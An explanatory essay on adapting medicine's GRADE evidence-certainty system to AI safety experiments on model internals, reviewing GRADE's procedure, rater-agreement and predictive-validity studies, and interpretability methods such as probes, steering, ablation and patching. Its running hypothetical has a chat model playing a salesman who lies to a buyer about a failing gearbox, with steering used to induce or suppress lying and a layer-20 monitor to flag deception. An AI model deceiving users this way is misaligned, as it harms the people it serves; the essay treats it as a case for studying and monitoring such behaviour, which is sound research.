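# Grading the certainty of evidence in AI safety experiments with rules set in advance

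## How GRADE rates evidence and how experiments on model internals work

Grading the certainty of evidence means using stated criteria to rate how confident one may be in a research finding. Medicine does this with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence for each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, has no scale in comparable use. Researchers could create one by borrowing GRADE's structure and adding predeclared rules, which are decision rules they write down and fix before seeing the data the rules apply to. These rules would set how large an effect must be to count, define a null result (an effect that researchers cannot tell apart from zero, or one too small to matter), and set how far the effect must depend on the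 particular variable named in the claim, a property called specificity.

The need for grading is clearest in work on model internals, the numbers and structures inside a neural network rather than the text it produces. Suppose a team responsible for a chat model reads that the model "represents deception in layer 20". The team could build a monitor that reads layer 20 and raises an alarm when the model is about to mislead a user, or it could decide that the finding is too weak to build on. "Represents" may mean that somebody found a statistical pattern in a few hundred conversations, or it may mean that changing layer 20 makes the model stop lying, which is a much stronger claim.

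### The GRADE procedure

By the end of the 1990s, medicine had several rival ways of grading evidence, and having so many caused confusion. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal collaboration formed in 2000 to address their shortcomings, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use the system it produced. Over two decades the guidance grew across many papers, and some of it went out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for a shorter restatement, Core GRADE. A group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University published it as seven articles in the *BMJ* between April and June 2025. Core GRADE covers comparisons of one treatment with one alternative.

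The GRADE working group defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or inside a range. Reviewers therefore have to specify the threshold, such as zero effect or the smallest benefit a patient would care about, before they can rate the evidence.

*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the steps. It is a chapter of the handbook for authors at Cochrane, an international producer of systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the existing studies on one question. Reviewers choose the outcomes that matter for the decision, at most seven for the summary table, and rate each one separately rather than giving a single mark to a trial or treatment. The same trials can be good evidence about deaths and poor evidence about pain, because an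 assessor who knows which patients received the drug may score their pain differently but is unlikely to miscount deaths.

Study design sets the starting level. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, in which patients or their doctors decide, start at low because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't in other ways that affect the outcome, a problem called confounding. Reviewers who assess observational studies with ROBINS-I, a newer and more detailed instrument, may start them at high as well, but should then normally take off two levels for confounding, which puts the evidence back at low.

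Reviewers begin at the starting level and consider five possible reasons to lower the rating. A serious problem lowers it by one level and a very serious one by two, but never below "very low".

Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as assessors knowing which treatment each patient received, or large numbers of patients being lost to follow-up. Reviewers judge each study, then consider how much of the pooled result comes from the faulty ones. They should usually rate down if faulty studies dominate, and *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers 55% or 65% of the statistical weight as possible thresholds. If there is enough sound evidence, reviewers instead compare the results of the sound and faulty studies. They keep the rating if the results agree, since the faults probably did little damage, and use only the sound studies if the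 results differ.

Inconsistency means that the studies give widely different answers and nobody can explain why. If reviewers can explain the difference, for example because a drug works in severe cases but not in mild ones, they can report two findings and need not mark down either.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question a reader wants answered and the question the studies addressed. The patients may be younger, the dose higher, or the outcome only a stand-in for the one that matters, as when a trial measures bone density and the reader cares about fractures. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from the disease, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The viral protein to which the antibodies bind then changed, and laboratory tests showed that they neutralised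 the new variants far less well. Although the trials were still sound, a guideline panel treated them as very indirect evidence about people infected with the new variants, and recommended strongly against the drugs. There were no trials in these patients, so the panel had to argue from mechanism, which Guyatt and colleagues regard as less secure than a direct test.

Imprecision means too little data. The usual sign is a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) that crosses the chosen threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check for suspiciously large effects, because large early effects often fail to replicate. When a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than 40%, or possibly 30%, reviewers compare the number of participants with the "optimal information size". This is the number that one well-planned trial would need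 to detect a modest reduction of 20% or 25%, typically with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect.

Publication bias arises when the studies reviewers can find are not a fair sample of those researchers ran. Core GRADE 4 cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive.

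Reviewers can also raise a rating, which in practice they do for observational studies. The Cochrane handbook allows three reasons. The first is a large effect. Observational studies of bicycle helmets found that they cut the odds of head injury by about two thirds (odds ratio 0.31, interval 0.26 to 0.37). No obvious bias could produce an effect that large, so Schünemann and colleagues suggest a rating of moderate. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. The third applies when the likely biases all work against the finding. For example, an older diabetes drug caused a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so doctors watched for the same harm from a related drug, metformin, and would probably have over-reported it. Very large studies still found no link. Core GRADE keeps only the first two reasons and adds a warning that a third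 factor can produce a dose-response gradient. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but this was because smoking caused the cancer and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The final level, from high to very low certainty, expresses how confident reviewers are in stating what the truth is. It does not settle what anyone should do. Recommendations have their own scale, strong or conditional, for or against an action. The working group asks guideline panels to consider certainty, the balance of benefits and harms, how much people value each outcome, and matters such as cost and feasibility. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a forum notice that reprints the summary points of the last Core GRADE article, states that high or moderate certainty typically supports strong recommendations, and low or very low certainty conditional ones. The antibody case is an exception. A safety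 team could likewise decide to run a cheap monitor based on low-certainty evidence but refuse to make it the only safeguard, even if the evidence were of moderate certainty.

### One example, rated from start to finish

The Cochrane handbook examines whether compression stockings prevent blood clots on long flights. Nine randomised trials with 2,821 passengers addressed this question and produced enough data to rate three of the outcomes.

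| Outcome | Trials (participants) | Without stockings | With stockings | Relative risk (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clot without symptoms, low-risk passengers | 9 (2,637) | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | High |
| Clot in a surface vein | 8 (1,804) | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 | 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13) | Moderate |
| Swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 6 (1,246) | 6 to 9 points | 4.7 points lower (4.5 to 4.9) | does not apply | Low |

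All three start at high certainty because the studies are randomised trials. For deep vein clots, multiplying the risk without stockings, 10 per 1,000, by the relative risk of 0.10 gives a risk with stockings of 1 per 1,000. The confidence interval is well below a relative risk of 1, which would mean no difference, and the handbook does not rate the evidence down. The numbers of trials and participants in the first row include the high-risk passengers because the relative risk is calculated from all the trials together.

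The interval for surface veins runs from 0.18 to 1.13, which includes both a large benefit and a small increase in clots, so this outcome loses one level for imprecision. Swelling has the narrowest interval and the most striking effect in the table but the lowest rating, because nobody had validated the scale (indirectness) and the people measuring swelling were not blinded to who wore stockings (risk of bias). A narrow interval reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. This matters a good deal for AI experiments, where another ten thousand measurements may cost a few dollars.

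No passenger died, and none developed a clot with symptoms or a clot in the lungs. In a Cochrane review of the same question, *Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis in airline passengers*, Clarke, Broderick and colleagues (2021) conclude that they cannot assess the effect of stockings on these outcomes, and that trials able to do so would have to be very large. According to a footnote in the handbook, certainty about lung clots might be high if the trials looked for them properly and none occurred in 2,821 people. The two positions are compatible, because one can be fairly sure that any difference in absolute risk is tiny without knowing whether stockings halve the risk.

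Even the "high" in the first row is open to argument under the 2025 guidance. A 90% reduction is far above the 40% at which reviewers using Core GRADE are expected to check the sample size. For a risk of 10 per 1,000 and a hoped-for reduction of 25%, the standard formula gives a required sample of more than 40,000 participants, and the trials had 2,637. A reviewer who followed Core GRADE would at least consider rating down. A colleague could reply that the estimate of absolute benefit is already precise, at seven to ten clots avoided per 1,000 passengers. Both would be applying published guidance, which is one reason researchers have studied how often raters agree.

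The question can change a rating as much as the data can. *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024) uses the example of six observational studies of breakfast cereal, which together gave a relative risk of death of 0.85 (interval 0.79 to 0.92) for people who ate it. If the question is whether eating cereal would make people live longer, trials would be the right design, so the evidence starts at low. It drops to very low because the studies disagreed with one another (I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 77.5%). If the question is only whether cereal eaters die less often, for whatever reason, observational studies are the right design. The evidence then starts at high, loses the same single level for inconsistency, and ends at moderate, two levels above the rating for the causal question.

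### What an experiment on model internals does

Experiments on language models raise the same two questions, and which of them an experiment can address depends on its method. The following example applies to all the methods. A chat model plays a used-car salesman. Its instructions are to sell a car, and they include the fact that the gearbox is failing. A buyer asks whether the car has any faults, and the model answers no.

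A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, which each layer updates in turn. An activation is the list at a given layer and token. Let *h* be the activation at layer 20 on the last token before the salesman's reply. *h* must contain any information about the gearbox, the buyer and the model's own next words that the model has computed by then and will pass on through that point.

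A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations. They might collect 500 conversations in which the model lies and 500 in which it tells the truth, record *h* in each, and fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for lies and negative for truths. (The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results.) They then test the probe on conversations they didn't use to fit it. If it sorts 95% of them correctly, layer 20 holds information that separates the two sets, but the model may not use that information. The information also may not concern lying. If most of the lies came from salesmen and most of the truths from librarians, the probe could be detecting sales talk instead.

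The thousands of numbers in *h* can also serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and the probe's weights define one. Another common method subtracts the average activation in the truthful conversations from the average in the lying ones, which gives an arrow *v* that points from the truthful average to the lying one. When researchers write that a model represents deception "as a direction", they mean that an activation's position along such an arrow tracks how deceptive the model is being.

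Steering uses the direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the number α sets the strength and sign of the change. A negative α should make the salesman admit to the gearbox problem, and a positive α should make a salesman who was told to be frank start to lie.

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove something from the model's computation and measure how its behavior changes. To ablate a direction, they first scale *v* to length 1 and then replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which removes the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest. If the salesman still lies as often as before, he did not need that direction in layer 20, or the model had another way to reach the same answer. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value.

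Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers run the salesman twice, once with orders to sell at any price and once with orders to be frank, and save *h* from the frank run. They then repeat the lying run with the saved activation pasted in at the same place. A common measure is the gap between the log probabilities of "no" and "yes" as the model's first word. If the gap is *L* in the lying run, *F* in the frank run and *P* in the patched run, then (*P* − *L*)/(*F* − *L*) is the share of the difference that the patch carries over. It is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if the patched run's gap matches the frank run's. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the difference is located. Unlike in steering, the pasted numbers are ones that the model itself produced, although it may never produce them alongside the other activations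 in the lying run.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to approximate each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. In symbols, *h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant offset, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero for any given activation. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They name them after training, by reading the passages on which each feature is strongest. A feature that is active when the salesman hides the gearbox fault might be labelled "deception", though "sales talk" or "cars in poor repair" could fit the same passages.

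A circuit is a set of the model's parts and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. In the example, it might include one part that carries the fact about the gearbox forward from the instructions, another that registers the order to sell, and a third that combines the two and suppresses the admission. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check that the model still lies. They then ablate the circuit itself and check that the model stops lying.

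Probes and feature labels supply evidence of association. Steering, ablation and patching intervene in the model, so they provide evidence about causes, and a claim about a circuit depends on such interventions. The safety team's plan determines which kind of evidence it needs. An alarm needs only a reading that reliably rises when the model lies, while a plan to make the model honest by deleting a direction needs a causal claim. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt describe a close medical parallel in a review of 11 observational studies of nocturia, the habit of waking at night to urinate. People who had it died more often (relative risk 1.27, interval 1.16 to 1.40). The reviewers rated the certainty as moderate for identifying patients at risk, and as very low for treating nocturia to prevent deaths.

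### A body of studies and a single experiment

GRADE cannot be applied to such experiments unchanged. Its first step separates randomised from observational studies, which in medicine accounts for most of the difference in ratings. A researcher with access to a model can run the same conversation with and without an intervention and hold everything else fixed, which is tighter control than any trial can achieve with patients. Nearly every steering or patching experiment would therefore start with a rating of high. The serious doubts are whether the intervention changed deception in particular or merely disturbed the model, whether the label fits, and whether the result holds for the next version of the model. GRADE could file some of these under risk of bias or indirectness, but it has no domain for specificity.

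A larger difference is that GRADE rates a body of evidence, while a finding about model internals may rest on one experiment in one paper. Two of the five reasons to rate down, inconsistency and publication bias, are about how studies relate to one another. When an outcome has only one study, the Cochrane handbook tells reviewers to record "none" under inconsistency, so the study is not rated down for inconsistency even though there is no other result to compare it with.

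Medical reviewers have run into this problem too. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* question-and-answer page, Lukman Thalib describes a review in which one outcome rested on a single small trial, with a handful of events in the control group and one in the treatment group. The confidence interval just excluded no effect, and the rating came out higher than the team thought it deserved. Guyatt replies that people considering a treatment need a rating however many studies exist. He argues that reviewers can justify a lower rating here. The trial would certainly fall short of the optimal information size, so they could lower the rating by two or even three levels, and they may suspect unpublished studies even when they have found only one study. More generally, he says that if the rating seems too high, the reviewers have misapplied GRADE, because ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful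 gestalts of the people making the ratings".

In another exchange on the same page, a reader asks about a hypothetical review in which two large, well-conducted trials, with 2,950 patients between them, give a relative risk of death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. Guyatt would be inclined to take off two levels for imprecision. But if the evidence had already lost a level for some other reason, he might take off only one if "low" seemed to describe the evidence as a whole better than "very low". The deduction for one fault therefore depends on the overall rating that the rater thinks is right. The handbook similarly advises authors to avoid giving an impression of "formulaic or algorithmic reporting".

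A predeclared rule forbids this adjustment. Before the steering experiment, researchers might commit to calling the evidence moderate only if steering lowers the salesman's rate of lying by at least 20 percentage points and a random push of the same length changes it by less than five. If the results are 19 and six, the evidence does not qualify as moderate, whatever anyone's overall impression. The rule protects against a rater who would like the finding to be true, who in AI research is often the person who ran the experiment. But it also prevents raters from correcting a badly chosen threshold or responding to a fault that nobody foresaw. That is a considerable loss for a single experiment, because there are no other studies to expose the fault.

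GRADE also sets some rules in advance, so the difference is one of degree. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt insist that reviewers specify their thresholds beforehand to keep bias out of the review, but reviewers can seldom do this before the studies exist. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) describes evidence syntheses as "mostly retrospective exercises", and they often depend on weak data that nobody can now repair. A team about to run an experiment can still change the design so that the experiment can pass or fail the rule set for it.

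Such a scheme should not be called GRADE. The working group discourages "modified GRADE approaches", and its minimum requirements include explicit consideration of every domain and tables based on systematic reviews. A single experiment rated against fixed thresholds would not meet them. The ratings high, moderate, low and very low could still be useful for such an experiment, but "moderate" for the claim about layer 20 would mean only that one experiment had met certain thresholds. For the claim about surface-vein clots, it means that reviewers had weighed eight trials and found one serious fault.

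## How reliable and how predictive GRADE ratings have been

Researchers have tested GRADE by giving several raters the same evidence and measuring how well their grades matched, and by checking whether results with high grades held up better than results with low ones when new trials arrived. Both tests matter to anyone who wants to borrow the scale, because a grade depends on who assigned it when raters disagree, and even raters who agree perfectly can still mislead readers if their grades don't predict which results last.

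### Agreement between raters

Two raters who tick boxes at random will sometimes agree, so the raw percentage of agreement overstates their reliability. Many studies therefore use kappa, κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of outcomes precise and 20% imprecise. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 74%, κ is 0.06/0.32, or about 0.19. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial.

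Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, applied GRADE to three systematic reviews from their own centre. The reviews covered drugs for bronchiolitis (a chest infection in infants), treatments for torn shoulder tendons, and pain relief after hip fracture. Two people graded each review independently. The graders all had years of experience with systematic reviews but no formal training in GRADE. In a larger test, *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012) asked 22 experienced reviewers to grade ten outcomes from reviews of antidepressants and arthritis drugs. Most of these reviewers came from research centres funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Both teams used the agency's close variant of GRADE, which treats publication bias as optional and calls the lowest grade "insufficient".

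The κ columns below show Hartling and colleagues' results. The AC1 columns show those of Berkman and colleagues, who used a statistic related to κ that works better when nearly all ratings fall into one category. Where κ could not be calculated because one rater gave the same answer every time, the table shows raw agreement as a percentage.

| Domain | Bronchiolitis (κ) | Shoulder tendons (κ) | Hip fracture (κ) | Randomised drug trials (AC1) | Observational drug studies (AC1) |
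|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 (outcomes with trials only) | 0.20 (all ten outcomes) |

Raters agreed most when they had a number and a rough cut-off for it. To judge consistency, Hartling's raters relied heavily on I², a measure of disagreement between studies. They usually called results inconsistent above 50% and consistent below 20%, and their agreement (κ) was 0.84 and 0.79 in two of the three reviews. Agreement on precision was poor in all three reviews. Often nobody had pooled the studies, so there was no single confidence interval to judge, and many outcomes had no accepted threshold to compare an interval with. Hartling and colleagues found it "critical"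 to set such a threshold for each outcome beforehand, which was not standard at the time. Agreement on risk of bias also suffered because raters had no rule for turning a cohort study's score of 0 to 9 into low, medium or high risk.

Both teams also had trouble with null results. In one of Hartling's examples, patients on treatment and on placebo spent the same time in hospital. The confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude any important difference, and the sample exceeded the 400 participants required by the GRADE software's handbook. The raters still could not tell whether to call the finding precise, because the handbook's figure was meant for positive effects. Null results like this will come up constantly in AI experiments, so a grading scheme for them needs a separate sample-size rule for claims that an intervention does nothing.

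Agreement fell most when reviewers combined their domain ratings into an overall grade. When Berkman's reviewers judged randomised trials, they agreed moderately or substantially on three of the four domains but barely agreed on the overall grade. Agreement on the domains did not predict agreement on the grade, and the agency let each centre combine the domains in its own way. Discussion in pairs improved most of the domain ratings but raised agreement on the overall grade only from 0.20 to 0.24. In the one exercise that included a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical result) of randomised trials, however, the reviewers agreed substantially on both the domains and the grade.

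### What training and structure add

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, found much better reliability. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group did two training exercises and then judged the quality of evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. With GRADE, the reliability coefficient for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

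The gap between these figures and the earlier ones may arise partly because these describe an average over several raters. Mustafa and colleagues report 0.74 to 0.80 for three raters and 0.79 to 0.84 for four. A coefficient that rises with the number of raters usually measures the reliability of their average grade, which is steadier than any one person's grade. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Setting *r* at 0.5 gives 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 for two, three and four raters, which is close to the published numbers. One trained rater working alone would then have a reliability of about 0.5, much like the raters in other studies. The gain over unaided impressions remains large, but nobody rated the outcomes twice without GRADE, so some of the gain may come from looking at the evidence a second time. Gordon Guyatt and other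 developers of GRADE co-wrote the study.

Courses also help, at least by their teachers' standards. *The impact of an online course on agreement rates* (Dorneles, Stein and colleagues, 2024) followed 65 Brazilian researchers through an eight-week online GRADE course. The 48 who finished agreed more than before with one another and with a standard answer on the overall grade. After the course, about 78% of them rated the evidence low or very low, so some of the increased agreement may reflect a shared tendency to grade strictly. They also graded different reviews before and after the course, and the study had no comparison group.

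*Effect of standardized training* compares trained and barely trained raters more directly, but for one of GRADE's inputs, Cochrane's tool for judging risk of bias in a trial. It measures how well inexperienced raters matched a reference set by experienced raters. With standardised training, κ ranged from 0.41 to 0.90 across the tool's items. With minimal training, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.81. The gap between the two groups was widest, at 0.52, for the item on missing outcome data. Experience alone may not improve agreement as training does. Berkman's more experienced reviewers tended to agree more on domain ratings but less on overall grades, although few of these differences were statistically significant.

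Recent results are similar. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, had 13 assessors grade network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, partly through indirect evidence. Agreement among assessors using GRADE ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 across four outcomes. The median time per network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes.

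Wu, Chung and colleagues, in *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, randomly assigned trained raters to grade the same 100 Cochrane reviews with either GRADE or a rival scale, CHIMERAS. Reliability was 0.38 with GRADE and 0.54 with CHIMERAS, though the difference deserves some caution because the team had developed CHIMERAS itself. The GRADE group rated 77% of the reviews low or very low and 11% high, while the CHIMERAS group rated 10% low or very low and 54% high or very high. It is more worrying that the two groups reached nearly opposite views of the same literature, even though raters within each group agreed tolerably well. Finding out which group was right requires comparing their grades with later evidence, because raters can agree and still be wrong.

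### Whether high grades mark results that last

For *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and their colleagues collected 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reports. Each contained more than eight randomised trials, and its Cochrane authors had graded it high. The team took the final pooled estimates as the truth. An investigator then reconstructed earlier stages of the evidence by pooling only the first few trials, such as the first four or six. This produced 160 documents like those a reviewer might have seen years before. Thirteen professional reviewers graded them, two to each document, without knowing the final result or each other's grades. They used the US agency's variant of GRADE, and six of the 13 had applied GRADE to no more than five reviews.

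The raters graded 17 documents high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.56 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.68). An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the documents rather than between raters. It counts near misses as partial agreement, whereas an ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between high and moderate the same as one between high and very low. So the 0.56 is not strictly comparable with Hartling's 0.44.

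Gartlehner and colleagues counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size, using three definitions of "similar". They compared their results with an earlier survey in which 208 producers and users of reviews stated how often they expected results at each grade to hold. Respondents expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to remain stable, but 71% did under the strictest definition and 76% under the other two. They expected no more than 33% of estimates based on insufficient evidence to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under all three definitions.

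The shortfall for high-graded evidence amounts to only two or three documents out of 17. The rates of 71% and 76% correspond to 12 and 13 documents, and 15 would have met the experts' expectation. The finding that insufficient evidence exceeded expectations is somewhat firmer, because under the two looser definitions its whole confidence interval lay above the range the experts had given. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* concludes that many low and insufficient grades appear too strict.

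Those comparisons concern calibration, which is whether results at a given grade hold as often as people expect. Discrimination is whether the results that hold have better grades than the ones that don't. To measure it, the team paired every stable estimate with every unstable one. The concordance index, or C index, is the share of pairs in which the stable estimate had the higher grade, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scale gives 1. The index was 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58 under the three definitions of stability, with intervals running from about 0.5 to 0.67. Given the spread of grades, roughly a third of pairs would tie, so an index of 0.57 means that out of every 100 pairs, the stable estimate had the higher grade about 41 times, the lower grade about 27 times and the same grade about 32 times.

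Calibration failed in eight of the nine statistical tests. The team then chose, within the experts' ranges, the expected values closest to the data: 86% for high, 71% for moderate, 60% for low and 33% for insufficient. With these values, calibration became satisfactory under two of the three definitions. But the team picked them after seeing the results, and the change did not improve discrimination, because the C index depends only on the order of the grades.

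*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared the certainty ratings in 207 original Cochrane reviews with those in their updated versions, and the effect sizes in 192. The odds of evidence rising from low or very low to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds of it falling in the other direction (interval 1.19 to 4.12). Of the 39 reviews that began at very low, nine rose to moderate or high. No review fell from moderate or high to very low.

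The change measured here is in the rating, which the paper's title leaves unclear. The odds ratio comes from McNemar's test, which compares the number of reviews that moved up with the number that moved down. Among the pairs with effect sizes, these were 33 and 16. The ratio would still be two if low-rated and high-rated reviews changed at the same rate but twice as many had started low. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, examined another set of updates and found no such upward trend. Medical Brief, a news site that reprinted their figures, lists 103 of 151 reviews with an unchanged grade, 28 that went down and 20 that went up. Just over half of those updated reviews were rated low or very low, so unequal starting numbers may not fully explain the 2022 result. Still, high grades look only modestly more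 stable than low ones.

Djulbegovic and colleagues then compared the effect sizes by dividing one version's odds ratio by the other's, so that 1 means no change. The average was 1.02 both where the rating rose and where it fell, and 1.01 where it stayed the same. Because increases and decreases could cancel out in an average, the team also measured the size of the change regardless of direction. The median was 1.12 where ratings rose, 1.21 where they fell and 1.13 where they stayed the same. The direction of the effect reversed in only six reviews.

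This null result is imprecise. Only 16 ratings fell, so the interval around the second 1.02 runs from 0.44 to 2.37, which is consistent with effects that typically halved or doubled. The updates also contained 2,403 trials, against 1,814 in the originals. If they kept the earlier trials, as updates normally do, three quarters of the trials in the updates were already in the originals. In 71 cases the update added a single trial. The team found no difference when it repeated the analysis by number of trials added, but any comparison of a review with its own update is biased towards stability.

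### Why the findings fit together

A rating can change while the estimated effect stays about the same. Having only small trials makes an estimate uncertain but doesn't bias it in a particular direction. When reviewers add larger trials, the confidence interval narrows and they raise the grade, though the best estimate may hardly change. This could explain why Djulbegovic and colleagues found that low ratings change more often than high ones, while Gartlehner and colleagues found that grades are poor predictors of whether an estimate will hold. The effect-size results that Djulbegovic and colleagues reported in 2022 agree with Gartlehner and colleagues' earlier study.

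Djulbegovic and colleagues regard this as a failure of the grading method, because if faulty trials exaggerate benefits, evidence with low grades should show larger effects on average. They cite work in which poor random-sequence generation inflated effects by 11%, poor allocation concealment by 7% and a lack of double-blinding by 13%. They suspect that such biases are hard to see in GRADE ratings, which combine them with imprecision and other problems that have no consistent direction. That seems plausible, but they did not record why each review was downgraded, so it can't be tested with their data.

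Neither design fully tests GRADE. Gartlehner's sample contains only topics whose evidence was eventually graded high. Its low-graded documents are early evidence on those topics, and it excludes treatments whose evidence stayed thin or contradictory. This probably made low grades look too strict. The 2022 sample avoids that selection, but its grades can only be compared with a later version of the same review, not with a settled answer.

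Both samples also consist almost entirely of randomised trials, so they hardly test GRADE's largest deduction, the one for observational studies. The case for that deduction rests partly on well-known examples of trials contradicting observational studies. Observational studies indicated that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it before a large randomised trial suggested the opposite. A scale could separate such observational evidence from good trials and still have a C index near 0.57 among trials alone.

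*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, another analysis of Cochrane reviews updated between 2016 and 2021, gives some support to the top grade in particular. It also suggests that results rated moderate may be no more stable than those with lower ratings. If so, the useful distinction is between high and the other three levels, and distinguishing among those three adds little information about stability. That fits poorly with the usual practice of grouping moderate with high, which Djulbegovic and colleagues followed.

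### The objection that the criteria lack a justification

If the GRADE criteria are arbitrary, weak prediction is to be expected. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur, 2018) argues that they are, drawing mainly on the working group's 2004 guidance. Its chief objection is that inadequate blinding lowers a trial's rating by one level, and so does a commercial sponsor that raises a suspicion of selective reporting, though nobody has shown that these faults should reduce confidence equally. The grades are also only an order, with no fixed distance between them, so a drop from high to moderate need not equal a drop from moderate to low. The same fault can therefore reduce confidence in a randomised trial and an observational study by different amounts.

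Mercuri and colleagues find the thresholds for large effects no better justified. Under the 2004 rules, observational evidence could gain one level for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for one above 5 or below 0.2, if nothing else plausibly explained the result. They ask why the size of an effect should matter once other explanations have been ruled out. If unknown confounders remain, they may shrink the effect as easily as inflate it, or account for all of it. Many ordinary treatments also have effects too small to qualify. In one review of drugs that prevent further heart disease, only two of 21 studies had a relative risk below 0.5.

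The complaint about size is the weaker of the two. Only a very strong confounder could explain away a very large association, and strong confounders are harder to overlook. That supports raising the certainty rating for large effects, but it doesn't justify setting the thresholds at 2 and 5.

GRADE's developers have never presented the system as a calculation. The 2004 guidance, quoted by Mercuri and colleagues, says the framework "does not remove the need for judgment", and the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* describes the aim as a "common, transparent and sensible approach". On this view, taking off one level for each serious fault is a convention that makes raters show their reasons. A reader who thinks poor blinding matters more than sponsorship can see where the rater took off a level and disagree. Mercuri and colleagues answer that any panel can write down its reasons, and that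 people skilled enough to judge a "serious limitation" don't need a checklist.

The evidence on agreement counts against that last point. Mustafa's working-group members were as skilled as raters get, yet their unaided impressions agreed poorly until they went through the domains. Structure therefore improves consistency, but that doesn't justify the weights, and the developers' reply doesn't answer that part of the objection. Measurements such as the 11%, 7% and 13% above could in principle supply better weights, at least for risk of bias. The problem is sharper for a predeclared rule because it forbids later judgment, so whoever writes "20 percentage points" into a rule for a steering experiment can't defend that number by appealing to judgment and has to justify it some other way.

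### Calibrating a scale with few replications

Gartlehner and colleagues needed 50 topics with more than eight trials each to get 17 high-graded documents. By the standard formula, distinguishing a scale whose high grades hold 86% of the time from one whose high grades hold 71% of the time requires about 50 high-graded findings with known outcomes (at a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference). AI safety has far fewer repeated experiments, so nobody can yet attach a probability to a "high" grade for a claim such as that a model represents deception in layer 20. A paper should report which thresholds the experiment met without implying a probability. Expert opinion is a poor substitute, since the estimates of the 208 experts in medicine were far from the observed figures at both ends of the scale.

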